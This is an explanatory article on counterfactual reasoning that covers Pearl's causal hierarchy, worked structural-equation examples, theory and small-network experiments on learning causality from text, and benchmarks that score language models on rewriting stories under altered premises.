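# Separating fluent counterfactual storytelling from causal reasoning in language models

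## What a counterfactual question asks, and two ways to answer it

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened if some fact had been different, such as whether a patient would have recovered on another drug or whether a bridge would have held with thicker cables. Historians, courts, doctors and engineers ask such questions when they explain an event, assign blame for it or plan for the next one. People now also ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model nearly always returns something readable, but its answer may not follow from the changed fact, because it is possible to write a plausible alternative history without working out what the change would have caused.

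Philosophers have a standard pair of sentences for the difference at stake:

- If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald had not shot Kennedy, Kennedy would have lived.

Anyone who knows that a gunman killed President Kennedy in 1963 should accept the first sentence, because if the gunman was not Lee Harvey Oswald, it was someone else. The second sentence is true only if nobody else would have killed Kennedy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Counterfactuals* (2019), classes the first as an indicative conditional, which concerns what is actually the case, and the second as a subjunctive conditional, or counterfactual. The philosopher Ernest Adams introduced the example in 1970, but according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, both sentences in his version were about whether Kennedy is alive today.

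Three yes-or-no facts are enough to show how the two sentences differ: whether Oswald shot, whether anyone else shot, and whether Kennedy died. Kennedy dies if at least one person shoots. In the actual case, Oswald shot, nobody else did, and Kennedy died. A speaker of the first sentence keeps the death and supposes that Oswald didn't shoot, so someone else must have. A speaker of the second keeps the absence of other gunmen, removes Oswald's shot, and concludes that Kennedy doesn't die. Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues use this example in *CoBe*, a test of how language models edit stories, to contrast conditioning (treating the altered fact as observed and asking what else is then likely) with intervening (changing one event from outside and following its effects).

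The second sentence depends on more than the recorded events, because different causal arrangements can produce the same events but imply different counterfactuals. Suppose a backup gunman had orders to fire only if Oswald did not. The recorded events would be the same, down to the number of shots, but Kennedy would have died even without Oswald.

### The ladder of causation

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, known as the ladder of causation. The lowest level is association, or seeing, which covers questions such as what we can learn about a disease from a symptom. Its typical quantity is P(y | x), the probability of y given that we observe x. The middle level is intervention, or doing, which covers questions such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. Its typical quantity is P(y | do(x)), where do(x) means setting X to the value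 x from outside, so that X's usual causes no longer determine it. The top level is the counterfactual, or imagining, which covers questions such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. Its typical quantity is P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a two-page summary of the scheme, lists the Kennedy question at this level.

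A barometer illustrates the difference between the first two levels. Low air pressure moves the needle down and also brings storms, so a low reading is good evidence that a storm is coming. Pushing the needle down with a finger does nothing to the weather. In the notation, P(storm | low reading) is high, while P(storm | do(low reading)) is just the ordinary chance of a storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* adds that whoever sets the needle must do so independently of the pressure, for instance with a randomizing device. An experimenter who sets the needle to match the pressure will still see low readings before storms, but can't tell from this whether the needle causes them.

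The step from the second level to the third is harder to see, because both involve a change from outside. An experiment compares groups, so a drug trial can show that a treatment lowers the death rate. It can't show whether a particular patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it, because nobody can rerun her illness. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that information from one level almost never settles questions on the levels above it.

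### Computing a counterfactual

Answering a third-level question exactly requires a structural causal model, which consists of a set of equations and a probability distribution over unobserved background factors. Each variable of interest has one equation, which describes how its causes and some of the background factors produce it. The equations are directional, with the effect on the left and its causes on the right. A rearranged equation may still be true as arithmetic but false as a claim about what produces what.

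The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The gas level depends on the knob and on whether the gas is connected, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and on whether anyone has put meat on the grill. Suppose the knob is at high, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. To ask what would have happened with a low flame, we replace the equation for the flame with "flame = low" and leave every other equation alone. The meat now comes out rare. The knob and the gas level stay high, because a change should affect only downstream events, which are those that the altered event influences through some chain of causes.

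Pearl's recipe for a counterfactual has three steps. Abduction infers the background from the facts, intervention changes the premise, and prediction computes what follows. Numbers make the steps plain. Suppose a student's quiz score Y depends on hours of study X by the rule

Y = 2X + U

where U stands for everything else that matters (talent, sleep, luck), averages 0 across students, and is independent of X. One student studied for 3 hours and scored 10. What would she have scored after 1 hour?

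1. Abduction: 10 = 2 × 3 + U, so for this student U = 4.
2. Intervention: set X to 1, whatever led her to study for 3 hours.
3. Prediction: Y = 2 × 1 + 4 = 6.

Someone who skips the first step will look up students who studied for 1 hour, find that they average 2, and answer 2. That average is correct for the group, but this student scored 4 points higher than her study time accounts for, so 2 is too low for her. A randomized experiment would not fix the error, because students assigned to 1 hour would also average 2. In *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*, Pearl (2017) gives a shortcut for linear models, which is to add the effect of the change to the actual outcome. Here, 10 + 2 × (1 − 3) again gives 6.

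In that example the first two levels happen to agree. A case from Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, pulls all three apart. Time in an after-school programme (X), which the school assigns by lot, raises the amount of homework a student does (H), and both raise the exam score (Y). All three are in standard deviations from the average, and V and W are independent background factors:

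H = 0.5X + V
Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + W

A student named Joe has X = 0.5, H = 1 and Y = 1.5, which imply V = 0.75 and W = 0.75. If we replace the homework equation with H = 2 and keep Joe's programme time and W the same, we find that he would have scored 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9 with twice the homework. If the school could make every student do H = 2, the average score would be 0.8. Students who do that much homework of their own accord average 1.5 (assuming normally distributed background factors), because they have usually had more time in the programme as well.

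Most stories come without equations, so it can be unclear what to hold fixed. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem in 1947 with the sentence "If I had struck this match, it would have lit". We assume that there was oxygen and that the match was dry, but we cannot keep every actual fact, because one of them is that the match did not light. With a structural causal model, we keep the background conditions and change only the striking and its effects. In some cases, though, what to hold fixed still depends on the questioner's purpose. One such question is whether Caesar would have used the atom bomb or catapults if he had been in charge during the Korean War. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that either answer can sound right, depending on whether the conversation is about Caesar's brutality or his choice of weapons.

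A related difficulty is backtracking, or reasoning from a changed event back to its causes. A cook who hears "if the meat had come out rare" will naturally think that the flame must have been lower. Pearl's method rules this out by making the meat rare through a small miracle and leaving the flame where it was. A test of language models that follows Pearl will mark the cook's answer wrong, so a low score on such questions may partly reflect a different reading of the question. Backtracking is less of a worry when the premise is an ordinary choice or accident that could easily have gone the other way.

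### How a language model produces its answer

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first train it on a large body of text, much of it from the internet. At each point in a text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next. Developers then train the network further to follow instructions and to give answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. To answer a question, the trained model produces one token at a time, each based on the question and the text it has already written.

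A language model can also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought. This training often uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on problems whose answers a computer can check. For the quiz question above, the chain might contain the line "so U = 4", and later tokens can then depend on that line.

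This account does not establish what kind of process produces the answer to a what-if question. Predicting the next token is a first-level objective, but text contains a lot of third-level material, such as accident reports, court judgments and worked statistics exercises. A network might predict such text well by computing what the writers computed, or by learning which phrases tend to follow which.

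### Two hypotheses and what they predict

The counterfactual premise is the condition that a question alters. The first hypothesis, consequence tracking, is that the model does something equivalent to Pearl's three steps. It need not contain explicit equations, but its answer depends on the facts of the case, the premise and what causes what, as a correct calculation would. The second hypothesis is that the model recombines familiar text. It writes what usually goes with the premise, even if this changes the background without saying so. Raghavan and colleagues call this associational generation, and it produces the second gunman in the Kennedy example.

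The two hypotheses predict the same answer to many questions. For example, if a model is asked what would have happened if a dropped glass had landed on stone instead of carpet, both predict "it would have broken", because glasses do break on stone and people often write that they do. Correct answers to such questions can't show which hypothesis is right, however many the model gives.

The predictions differ when the premise is unusual. A model that tracks consequences should do about as well with a strange rule as with a familiar one, provided that it understands the rule and the steps are no harder. A model that recombines text should get worse as the premise gets rarer, and its errors should tend towards what is normally true. This return to real-world assumptions is one form of premise drift, which means any departure of an answer from the stated premise. The premise has to be unusual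 in writing, however. Ice that sinks in water is physically bizarre, but popular science books have explained many times what it would do to a lake in winter, and a model could repeat the explanation.

Another test replaces Oswald and Kennedy with an invented clerk and an invented minister but keeps every causal relation the same. The correct answer doesn't change, so consequence tracking predicts little change in the score. Recombination predicts a lower score, because the famous names are no longer there to prompt the sentences that surround them in the training text. The comparison is fair only if the prompt states all the relevant facts. The name "Kennedy" implies an open car and a known route, so removing it without stating those facts takes away information the model needs.

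The two hypotheses differ most clearly over events that the premise doesn't affect but that are tempting to change. Suppose that in a short story the barometer drops in the evening, a family brings in the washing, and a storm arrives overnight. A model is then asked how the story would have gone if the needle had stuck at "fair". Consequence tracking predicts that the storm still comes and the washing probably gets wet. Recombination predicts a dry night, because fair readings and fine weather go together in text. Since the hypotheses predict different stories, not just different error rates, even a single answer gives some evidence about which is right.

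A wrong answer does not by itself show recombination, because a model might reason correctly from a mistaken belief about how barometers work, or make an arithmetic error. The hypotheses can also both be true of the same model. It may recall the familiar links in a causal chain and compute the unfamiliar ones, or compute on short problems and fall back on stock phrases in long ones. A reasoning model may also behave differently when it has no room to write out its steps. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of each a given model does, and under what conditions. Patterns across matched questions are better evidence on that than any single score.

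Fluency is not evidence of whether a model reasoned causally or only told a plausible story, because training on human prose makes a fluent answer about equally probable in both cases. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory makes a similar point about video in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), noting that a video generator may produce strikingly realistic futures and still be an unreliable simulator if it does not preserve causal structure. The same problem applies to a chain of thought, which is text from the same network as the answer. A passage that reads like careful abduction could be a calculation that the answer depends on, or an imitation of one.

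## Whether causal reasoning can be learned from text: theory and small trained models

Judea Pearl has come close to arguing that training on text can never teach a network to track consequences. If that were true, every correct answer would have to be recombined text, and nobody would need to test the answers one by one. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes a passage in which Pearl places deep learning at the level of association. In his view, a system that optimizes any property of its data "while making no reference to the world outside the data" stays at that level. His argument combines a sound mathematical result about what can be inferred from data with a disputed claim that training text is data of the lowest, associational kind.

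### What seeing and doing leave open

Suppose a doctor tosses a fair coin to decide whether each patient gets a drug (X = 1) or not (X = 0). A second fair coin, U, which nobody can observe, stands for the patient's constitution. Y is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. In world A, Y = U, so the drug does nothing. In world B, Y = X xor U, so Y is 1 only when X and U differ. Half the patients in world B recover only with the drug, and the other half only without it.

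| X | U | World A: Y | World A: Y if X had been different | World B: Y | World B: Y if X had been different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The four rows are equally likely. In both worlds each combination of X and Y occurs a quarter of the time, so we can't tell the worlds apart by observation. Experiments don't help either, because in both worlds half the patients recover whether the doctor treats everyone or no one. However, a patient who got the drug and did not recover would have recovered without it in world B but not in world A. A population could also mix the two kinds of patient in any proportion, so the probability that the drug prevented this patient's recovery could be anything from 0 to 1.

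A similar gap exists one level down. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented population in which doctors mostly give a drug to people with high blood pressure, and only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure. About 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones. Yet 25% would survive if doctors treated everybody, and 40% would if they treated nobody. The drug looks helpful in the records because doctors mostly give it to people who were likely to live anyway.

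The general result is the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard proved for structural causal models with finitely many observed variables and no causal loops. In their terms, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one for a given model if every other model that matches the given model on the lower level also matches it on the higher. Data from the lower level would then be enough to answer the higher-level questions. They proved that the models in which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being one of them. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, proved a counterpart that uses a topological definition of smallness.

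The exceptions have probability 0, but some resemble everyday systems. If Y copies X with no hidden factor, experiments can answer every counterfactual question about them, and switches, locks and computer programs are often close to this. The theorem also assumes that the investigator knows nothing beyond the data. An investigator who knows which variables directly affect which can sometimes work out the effect of an intervention from observations alone. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general impossibility result.

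To use the theorem against language models, we therefore have to assume that text contains only observational data and that the network adds no helpful assumptions. The first of these is doubtful because, although a network only observes text, the text may report a randomized trial or explain how a lock works.

### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, accept that text offers a way around the theorem, and they use this to explain the correct answers without attributing causal reasoning to the models. In their opening example, a scientist can infer from measurements that temperature falls with altitude, while a language model can get the same fact from an encyclopedia article. They argue that such a model is a "causal parrot", which recites causal knowledge but cannot derive it.

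Their formal version relies on a meta structural causal model, in which observations answer questions about interventions in another model. They illustrate this with the finding that countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, presumably because rich countries have more of both. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. A country eats a lot of chocolate if it is rich and a coin lands heads, and it has many laureates if it is rich and another coin lands heads. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, as do half of the chocolate-eating ones, but making every country eat a lot of chocolate would leave the overall share at a quarter. The meta model has one variable, whose value is the causal diagram of this system, with arrows from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to laureates. The diagram shows that making a country eat more chocolate would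 not give it more laureates. A sentence in an article can give the same information, so a network can learn the answer to a second-level question by predicting text.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the causal fact was in its training data and repeating it minimized the training error. To prove this, they would have to find where the facts appear in the training data, show that the facts were the best answers under the training objective, and show that models do give them. They consider the first two steps close to infeasible, so their experiments address only the third.

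They gave three sets of questions to GPT-3, Luminous and OPT, and later to GPT-4. The first set was about everyday physics, such as what we can infer about a table from a ball rolling off it. In the second, the models were given chains such as "A causes B, B causes C" and had to say whether A causes C. The third used short chains with words in place of letters, including made-up words such as "Quab" and "Blaong". The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained no worked examples.

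| Model | Physics (36 questions) | Letter chains (20) | Word chains (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 61 | 45 | 33 |
| Luminous | 11 | 50 | 47 |
| OPT | 19 | 20 | 27 |
| GPT-4 | 92 | 100 | 87 |

These models date from 2020 to 2023, so their scores are no guide to how current models would do. The scores are also poor evidence for the conjecture. GPT-3 rose from 45% to 100% on the letter chains once the prompt included worked examples. Luminous and OPT improved too, but partly because they tended to give the same answer to every question, and a model that always answers "yes" scores 75%. Zečević and colleagues point out that an earlier version of their paper was public before OpenAI trained GPT-4, so GPT-4 may have seen the physics and letter-chain questions. They do not suggest this about the word chains, where GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions with made-up words, even though no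 training text reports what a Quab causes. GPT-4 may have learned the general rule that causes chain together, but applying a general rule to unfamiliar things is much of what people mean by reasoning.

The models did worse at recalling which things cause which. Zečević and colleagues asked them about every pair of variables in six small systems with known causal diagrams. On the five systems they scored, GPT-4's F1 score was between 0.51 and 0.64, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of true links the model found with the share of its claimed links that were true. GPT-3's diagrams changed considerably when the researchers reworded the question.

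Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) had reported much better results on a public collection of 108 cause-effect pairs, in which a model is given the names of two quantities and must pick which causes the other. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) also cites their work for the finding that newer models answer counterfactual questions more accurately than older ones. Zečević and colleagues object that the pairs test only familiarity with the names. In one pair, the quantities are the week of measurement and the protein content of a cow's milk. This pair can be answered without any data on cows, because the protein content of milk can't affect the date. The objection is fair but limited. High accuracy on such pairs shows that a model can identify the usual direction of causation, but not that it can compute anything from it. Answering a counterfactual question still requires knowing the direction of causation,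 because that determines which events the change could affect.

### Experiments and mechanisms in text

Lampinen and colleagues respond to the "cannot" argument by arguing that passive data need not be observational. The results of a trial are still experimental when someone reads about them later, and training text is full of experiments, debugging sessions and explanations of what went wrong. This refutes the premise that a language model has only first-level data, but experimental data alone get the model no further than the second level. Even perfect reports of every possible experiment on the drug would not be enough to distinguish world A from world B.

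Answering third-level (counterfactual) questions requires the equations or some knowledge of their form, as Pearl notes in *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*. Text also contains a good deal of this information. For example, a repair manual explains which part moves which, and a program's source code specifies its mechanism exactly. Whether a network extracts this information from text is an empirical question.

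A prompt can also state the mechanism. If it says that Y = X xor U, that X was 1 and that Y was 0, a reader can work out that U was 1 and that Y would have been 1 if X had been 0. The theorem doesn't apply here because nothing has to be inferred from frequencies. A model that gets such a question wrong has failed at a calculation. Getting it right shows that the model can follow a stated rule, but not that it has learned how anything in the real world works.

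Lampinen and colleagues also showed that a network can learn by imitation how to experiment. They used systems of five variables, A to E, and the causal links among them changed from episode to episode. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed the effect on the others, and then used the results to make a target variable as large as possible. The network trained on records of the expert's choices. In those records, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test, D was the best means of raising E, and the network had to discover this through its own experiments. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices agreed with the expert's strategy more than with any of four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations.

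They then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond text prediction. It had to find out by experiment whether color, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked episodes in which the answer was always one of two properties, and in the test episode the answer was the third. Chinchilla could solve the test episode only if the worked episodes included explanations or reasoning.

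These results refute the claim that imitation can teach only the causal links present in the training data, but they depend on the learner being able to intervene during the test. Someone who asks whether a dead patient would have lived on another drug cannot intervene, so skill at experimenting is only indirect evidence of skill at counterfactual reasoning.

### Training on known causal systems

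In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) trained small networks directly on counterfactuals with known answers. Each training sequence lists pairs of numbers that follow the rule y = βx + u. Each sequence has its own slope β, and each pair has its own u. The sequence then indicates one pair and gives a new x, and the network must predict what that pair's y would have been. This is the quiz-score question from the previous section, except that the network must also estimate the slope.

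A 12-layer network with the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, came close to the lowest possible error on 100 new sequences. Three older designs also learned the task but needed more examples per sequence. Miller and colleagues then removed the attention layers, through which a network draws on earlier parts of its input. Without them, the network did no better than guessing the average, however many pairs it saw. The error fell when they spread the same eight attention units over more layers, and as the training sequences became more varied.

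They also proved that whenever u can be recovered from x and y, the counterfactual answer is a function of the observed pair and the new x. A network can therefore give the right answer without computing u as a separate step.

Their other task is closer to storytelling. A pair of equations describes how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together, with random shocks to both. The network receives one history, sampled at 15, 20 or 25 random times, and a different starting point, then generates the whole alternative history. It has to apply the same shocks as in the original, just as the storm in the barometer story should still arrive when the needle sticks. In one example, prey numbers ranged from 0 to 2.6 in the original, and the network correctly kept them between 1.05 and 1.15 in the alternative. Longer histories reduced the error for all four designs. The GPT-2 design had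 the highest error, though the differences between designs were within the margin of uncertainty.

Miller and colleagues trained their networks on the kind of answer they tested. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, also tested a network on systems for which it had seen no counterfactual answers. They invented a simple language for describing 59,049 systems of four variables, each with its own four-letter name. Some strings in this language report noisy outcomes, usually after interventions, and others give correct counterfactual answers. For 1,000 of the systems, the network saw only the reports. Its average error on counterfactual questions about those systems was 0.016, compared with 2.237 for always giving the average answer. On systems for which it had seen both kinds of string, its average error was 0.017.

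This is direct evidence against the claim that next-token prediction confines a network to association. It is consistent with the theorem because every system in the language is linear with additive noise, and experiments are enough to determine the equations of such systems. The network could have learned this form from the 58,049 systems whose counterfactual answers it had seen. If some of the other 1,000 had worked like world B, the network could not have detected it from the reports.

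A network that has learned to use experimental evidence may still not use it. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained networks of about 26 million parameters on artificial worlds and tested them on worlds where raising X raises Y, but a hidden common cause makes the two move in opposite directions. This is the drug example above with the signs reversed. Before each question, the network read four records from that world.

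| Records in the prompt | Right direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four observations | 7 of 50 | 14 | 29 |
| Two observations, two experiments | 18 of 50 | 13 | 19 |
| Four experiments | 41 of 50 | 5 | 4 |

The poor result with four observations is understandable, since observations alone don't settle the direction of an effect. The mixed case is more informative because the network had relevant evidence but often followed the correlation instead. When Xun deleted the observations from that network's prompts, the network gave the right direction in 7 of 9 worlds. Doubling the number of experiments while keeping the observations did not have this effect. A larger network, with 0.93 billion parameters, still gave the wrong direction in 31.8% of worlds with mixed records, compared with 6% with experiments alone. Even with experiments alone, though, it mostly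 predicted almost no effect. The same network can therefore behave as either hypothesis predicts, depending on what else is in the prompt.

### From small networks to large ones

All these networks learned under much easier conditions than ordinary text provides. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network trained on about 1.2 million strings in each of 300 rounds, in a language that labels every variable and marks every intervention. In the regression task of Miller and colleagues, nothing influences both x and y, whereas real data contain many hidden common causes. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce counterfactual reasoning, but not that training on internet text has done so.

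*Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds*, from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, studies a setting closer to the way large models acquire knowledge. Its benchmark is built on an invented world with a known causal diagram and true-or-false rules. The researchers turned cases from this world into text, fine-tuned (further trained) existing language models on it, and tested them on simple prediction, association and intervention. The models learned individual rules, and they could handle a shift in how often things happened if they had seen some examples from the shifted world. They struggled to combine rules into chains they had not seen, to deal with new kinds of scenario, and to carry knowledge from one task to another. The researchers conclude that the models had absorbed local causal facts without forming an accurate model of the invented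 world as a whole.

That weakness would matter for what-if questions, where a change often has to pass through several links before it reaches the event in question. But the benchmark stops at the second level of Pearl's hierarchy, so it contains no counterfactuals in his sense. It also tests rules that a model learned from examples during fine-tuning. A model that fails to combine such rules might still combine them correctly when the prompt lists them all.

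In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu et al. (2026) gave language models further training with the kind of reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. This improved specific causal reasoning skills, but only in models that were already competent enough at the start. Results from a weak model may therefore be a poor guide to how the same training would affect a stronger one.

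## Asking models to rewrite stories and explain what-if scenarios

The small networks in the previous section output numbers, which researchers could check against the correct values. People usually ask language models what-if questions in prose and get prose back. Many rewrites of a story can be valid, so someone has to decide what counts as a mistake, and that decision can affect a score as much as the choice of model does.

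### Counting shared words

*Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (Qin, Bosselut and colleagues, 2019) introduced TimeTravel, a collection of 29,849 rewritten story endings. Each item starts from a five-sentence story. One crowdworker changed the second sentence, and another rewrote the last three to fit, with as few edits as possible. In one story, Pierre loves Halloween, decides to go as a vampire and gets a black cape. If he decides to be a werewolf instead, the cape no longer makes sense, but most of the story can stay the same.

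The limit on edits serves the same purpose as Pearl's rule that only downstream events may change. Without this limit, a writer could satisfy almost any premise by inventing a new plot. The format also keeps earlier events fixed, because a model may rewrite only the sentences that follow the change.

Qin and colleagues tested 14 versions of GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models. Crowdworkers rated 100 endings from each version on a three-point scale. Versions trained on human rewrites kept to the original plot at least as well as people did (2.6 to 2.7, against 2.5). They scored only 1.5 to 1.8 for respecting the changed sentence, while people scored 2.5. These versions often copied the old ending and swapped a word or two. In one story, Rob trips over another player in a soccer match, apologizes, and plays the best game of his life. The changed sentence had him take up the guitar, and a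 trained version of GPT-2 wrote that he tripped over the guitar during the song and ended up playing the best song of his life.

This kind of copying raises the usual automatic scores. BLEU counts the word sequences that an answer shares with reference answers. A good reference keeps most of the original ending, so an answer that keeps nearly all of it scores well. The version of GPT with the highest BLEU score, 80, had the lowest human rating for respecting the change. Rewrites by people had a BLEU score of 65. Across 800 endings, BLEU correlated at 0.68 with the ratings for plot and at −0.18 with the ratings for respecting the change.

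The version that crowdworkers rated best for respecting the change (2.1) was not given the original ending. It continued the story from the new second sentence, which is ordinary text prediction, and kept little of the old plot. A story that fits the change is therefore weak evidence of counterfactual reasoning unless it also keeps the parts of the original that the change does not affect.

GPT and GPT-2 are far weaker than current models, so these scores are only of historical interest, but researchers still use the dataset. *DTO* (2026), which proposes a training method for story rewriting, uses it in its experiments.

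### Checking which events change

Raghavan and colleagues replaced the reference text with a list of conditions, so any rewrite that meets them is correct, whatever its wording. Each of CoBe's 2,377 scenarios has a short passage, 38 words on average, and lists which events must stay the same and which must change. The researchers wrote a core set by hand, used language models to produce variations, and personally checked the variations.

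In one scenario, Professor Vance has noticed that the night sky stays clear whenever he listens to classical music on the drive to his observatory. On the night of a rare comet he drives in silence, and clouds hide the comet. The model has to rewrite the passage as if he had listened to classical music. Music in a car does not affect the clouds, so the comet should still be hidden. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead wrote that the sky was clear and the professor had a brilliant view.

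The researchers worded each question in three ways, including "based on what would have happened instead had..." and "to illustrate what would have occurred had...", and averaged the results. They checked each answer for five types of error and marked it wrong if it contained any of them.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Changing an event that is not downstream | Vance plays music and the clouds disappear |
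| Not changing a downstream event | Rain has cancelled a child's soccer practice; the sport becomes badminton, but a wet court still cancels it |
| Using the wrong connecting word | Servers stay cool "due to" a record heatwave, instead of despite it |
| Getting a quantity wrong | A film goes straight to streaming, and the answer reports strong digital sales instead of lower box-office takings |
| Changing a hidden background fact | A woman walks east at 6 PM with the setting sun in her face |

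GPT-5.4-Pro got 55.7% of answers right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 52.4%. These were leading models in April 2026, and their margins of error overlap. Gemma-27B, a much smaller open model from Google, scored 48.5%, and four other small models scored between 33.6% and 43.9%. The most common error was changing events that the premise does not affect. Scores were lower than average on scenarios like the professor's, where two things merely coincide, but these make up only 4.8% of the benchmark, so they can't account for most of the failures.

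The all-or-nothing rule makes the models look worse than counting individual mistakes would. If an answer has to pass three independent checks, a model that passes each one 82% of the time will score about 55%. The first check is also stricter than its name suggests, because the grading prompt counts an unaffected fact as wrong if the rewrite changes it or leaves it out. A model that shortens the passage can therefore fail without having reasoned badly.

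Claude Opus 4.7 graded all the answers, including its own. It ranked third of the three large models, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but Raghavan and colleagues used no second judge that could have detected it. They compared Claude's verdicts with those of three human experts on 100 answers from one of the models. Claude agreed with the majority of the experts on 77, and in 21 of the other 23 cases it rejected an answer that the experts accepted. The reported figures imply that the experts passed 67 of the 100 answers and Claude passed 48, a difference of 19 points, which is several times the gap between the three large models' scores. Raghavan and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the experts' lack of specialist knowledge, for instance about catalysts, and partly to grammatical faults that the experts let pass.

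The experts did not agree very well with each other either. They were unanimous on 65 answers, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.5, where 1 is perfect.

Some of the answer keys are doubtful. In one passage, a gymnast holds an iron cross on the rings for 4 seconds and then lands the dismount. The premise extends the hold to 3 minutes. Gemini 3.1 Pro described a superhuman feat, a stunned crowd and a successful dismount. According to the key, she should fail to land because no human can hold the position that long. But that fact also rules out the premise, which the model had to accept. In another passage, someone hears that parking near a temple fills up early and leaves home before sunrise. When the premise made parking plentiful, GPT-5.4-Pro had the person leave after sunrise. In the key, the person still leaves early because the ceremony is in the morning, although most readers would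 probably assume parking was the reason.

### Changing the causes to fit the premise

A more general problem is that many of the edits CoBe forbids are sensible answers to a slightly different question. In one passage, a very high carbon content makes steel brittle, and the alloy fractures during forging. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rewrite this as if the alloy had not fractured. In its version, the carbon content was within optimal limits, which made the steel ductile, and the alloy survived. In the expected answer, the carbon is still high and the steel is still brittle, but the alloy does not fracture. Claude was right about the metallurgy, but it backtracked from the changed outcome to different causes, like the cook who inferred a lower flame from rare meat.

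Philosophers disagree about whether counterfactuals should work this way. If the laws of nature and the starting conditions determine everything that happens, an event could have been different only if a law had failed or the starting conditions had been different. Most philosophers follow David Lewis in accepting a small local failure of the laws, which he called a miracle, and Pearl's method works the same way. Several recent philosophers prefer to keep the laws and change the past. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gave this second view a general mathematical form.

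Another CoBe passage has the same structure as their main example. A surgeon sees a fracture on a scan and schedules an operation, and the staff prepare for it. The counterfactual premise is that he recommended physiotherapy instead. In the expected answer, the bone is still broken, so the baffled staff report the matter to the medical board. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that the bone was intact and that the staff processed the referral as usual. X is what the scan shows, Y is the surgeon's recommendation, and Z is what happens next, which depends on both X and Y. U, V and W are background factors.

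X = U
Y = X + V
Z = X + Y + W

Suppose X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so U = 1, V = 1 and W = −1. What would Z have been if Y had been 3?

With an intervention, we replace the second equation with Y = 3. X stays at 1, so Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. With backtracking, we keep all three equations, so X + V must equal 3 and at least one of them must change from its actual value. If only V changes, X is still 1 and Z is 3, the same as with the intervention. If only X changes, it becomes 2 and Z becomes 4. If both change by the same amount, X is 1.5 and Z is 3.5.

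To choose between these answers, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a probability distribution for how far each background factor may move from its actual value. With normal distributions, the most likely answer is

Z = 3 + r/(1 + r)

where r is the variance allowed to U divided by the variance allowed to V. In the surgeon's case, r expresses how much easier it is to imagine a different scan than to imagine a surgeon who ignores a clear fracture. A small r gives nearly the same answer as an intervention. With a large r we get something like Claude's answer, in which the scan changes and the ending changes with it.

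So backtracking requires a judgment that Pearl's method avoids, but it is not careless reasoning. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows that a more general framework, based on the closest alternative to the actual situation, can allow backtracking by letting the background conditions differ.

Of the two readings, intervention suits questions about what an event causes, and backtracking suits diagnosis, where the question is how the past must have been different. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also cite Reiss's argument that "counterfactuals in history are backtracking", because historians look for a likely change in earlier circumstances rather than supposing a miracle.

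#### How people read the question

In experiments, people have read counterfactual questions both as interventions and as backtracking. Many of these experiments use a firing squad scenario, in which Anne gives a signal, Bob and Chuck both shoot, and Dan dies. Either shot would have killed him. Participants are asked whether Dan would have survived if Bob had not shot. On the intervention reading, the answer is no, because Chuck still shoots. On the backtracking reading, Bob's failure to shoot suggests that Anne never gave the signal, in which case Chuck didn't shoot either and Dan survived.

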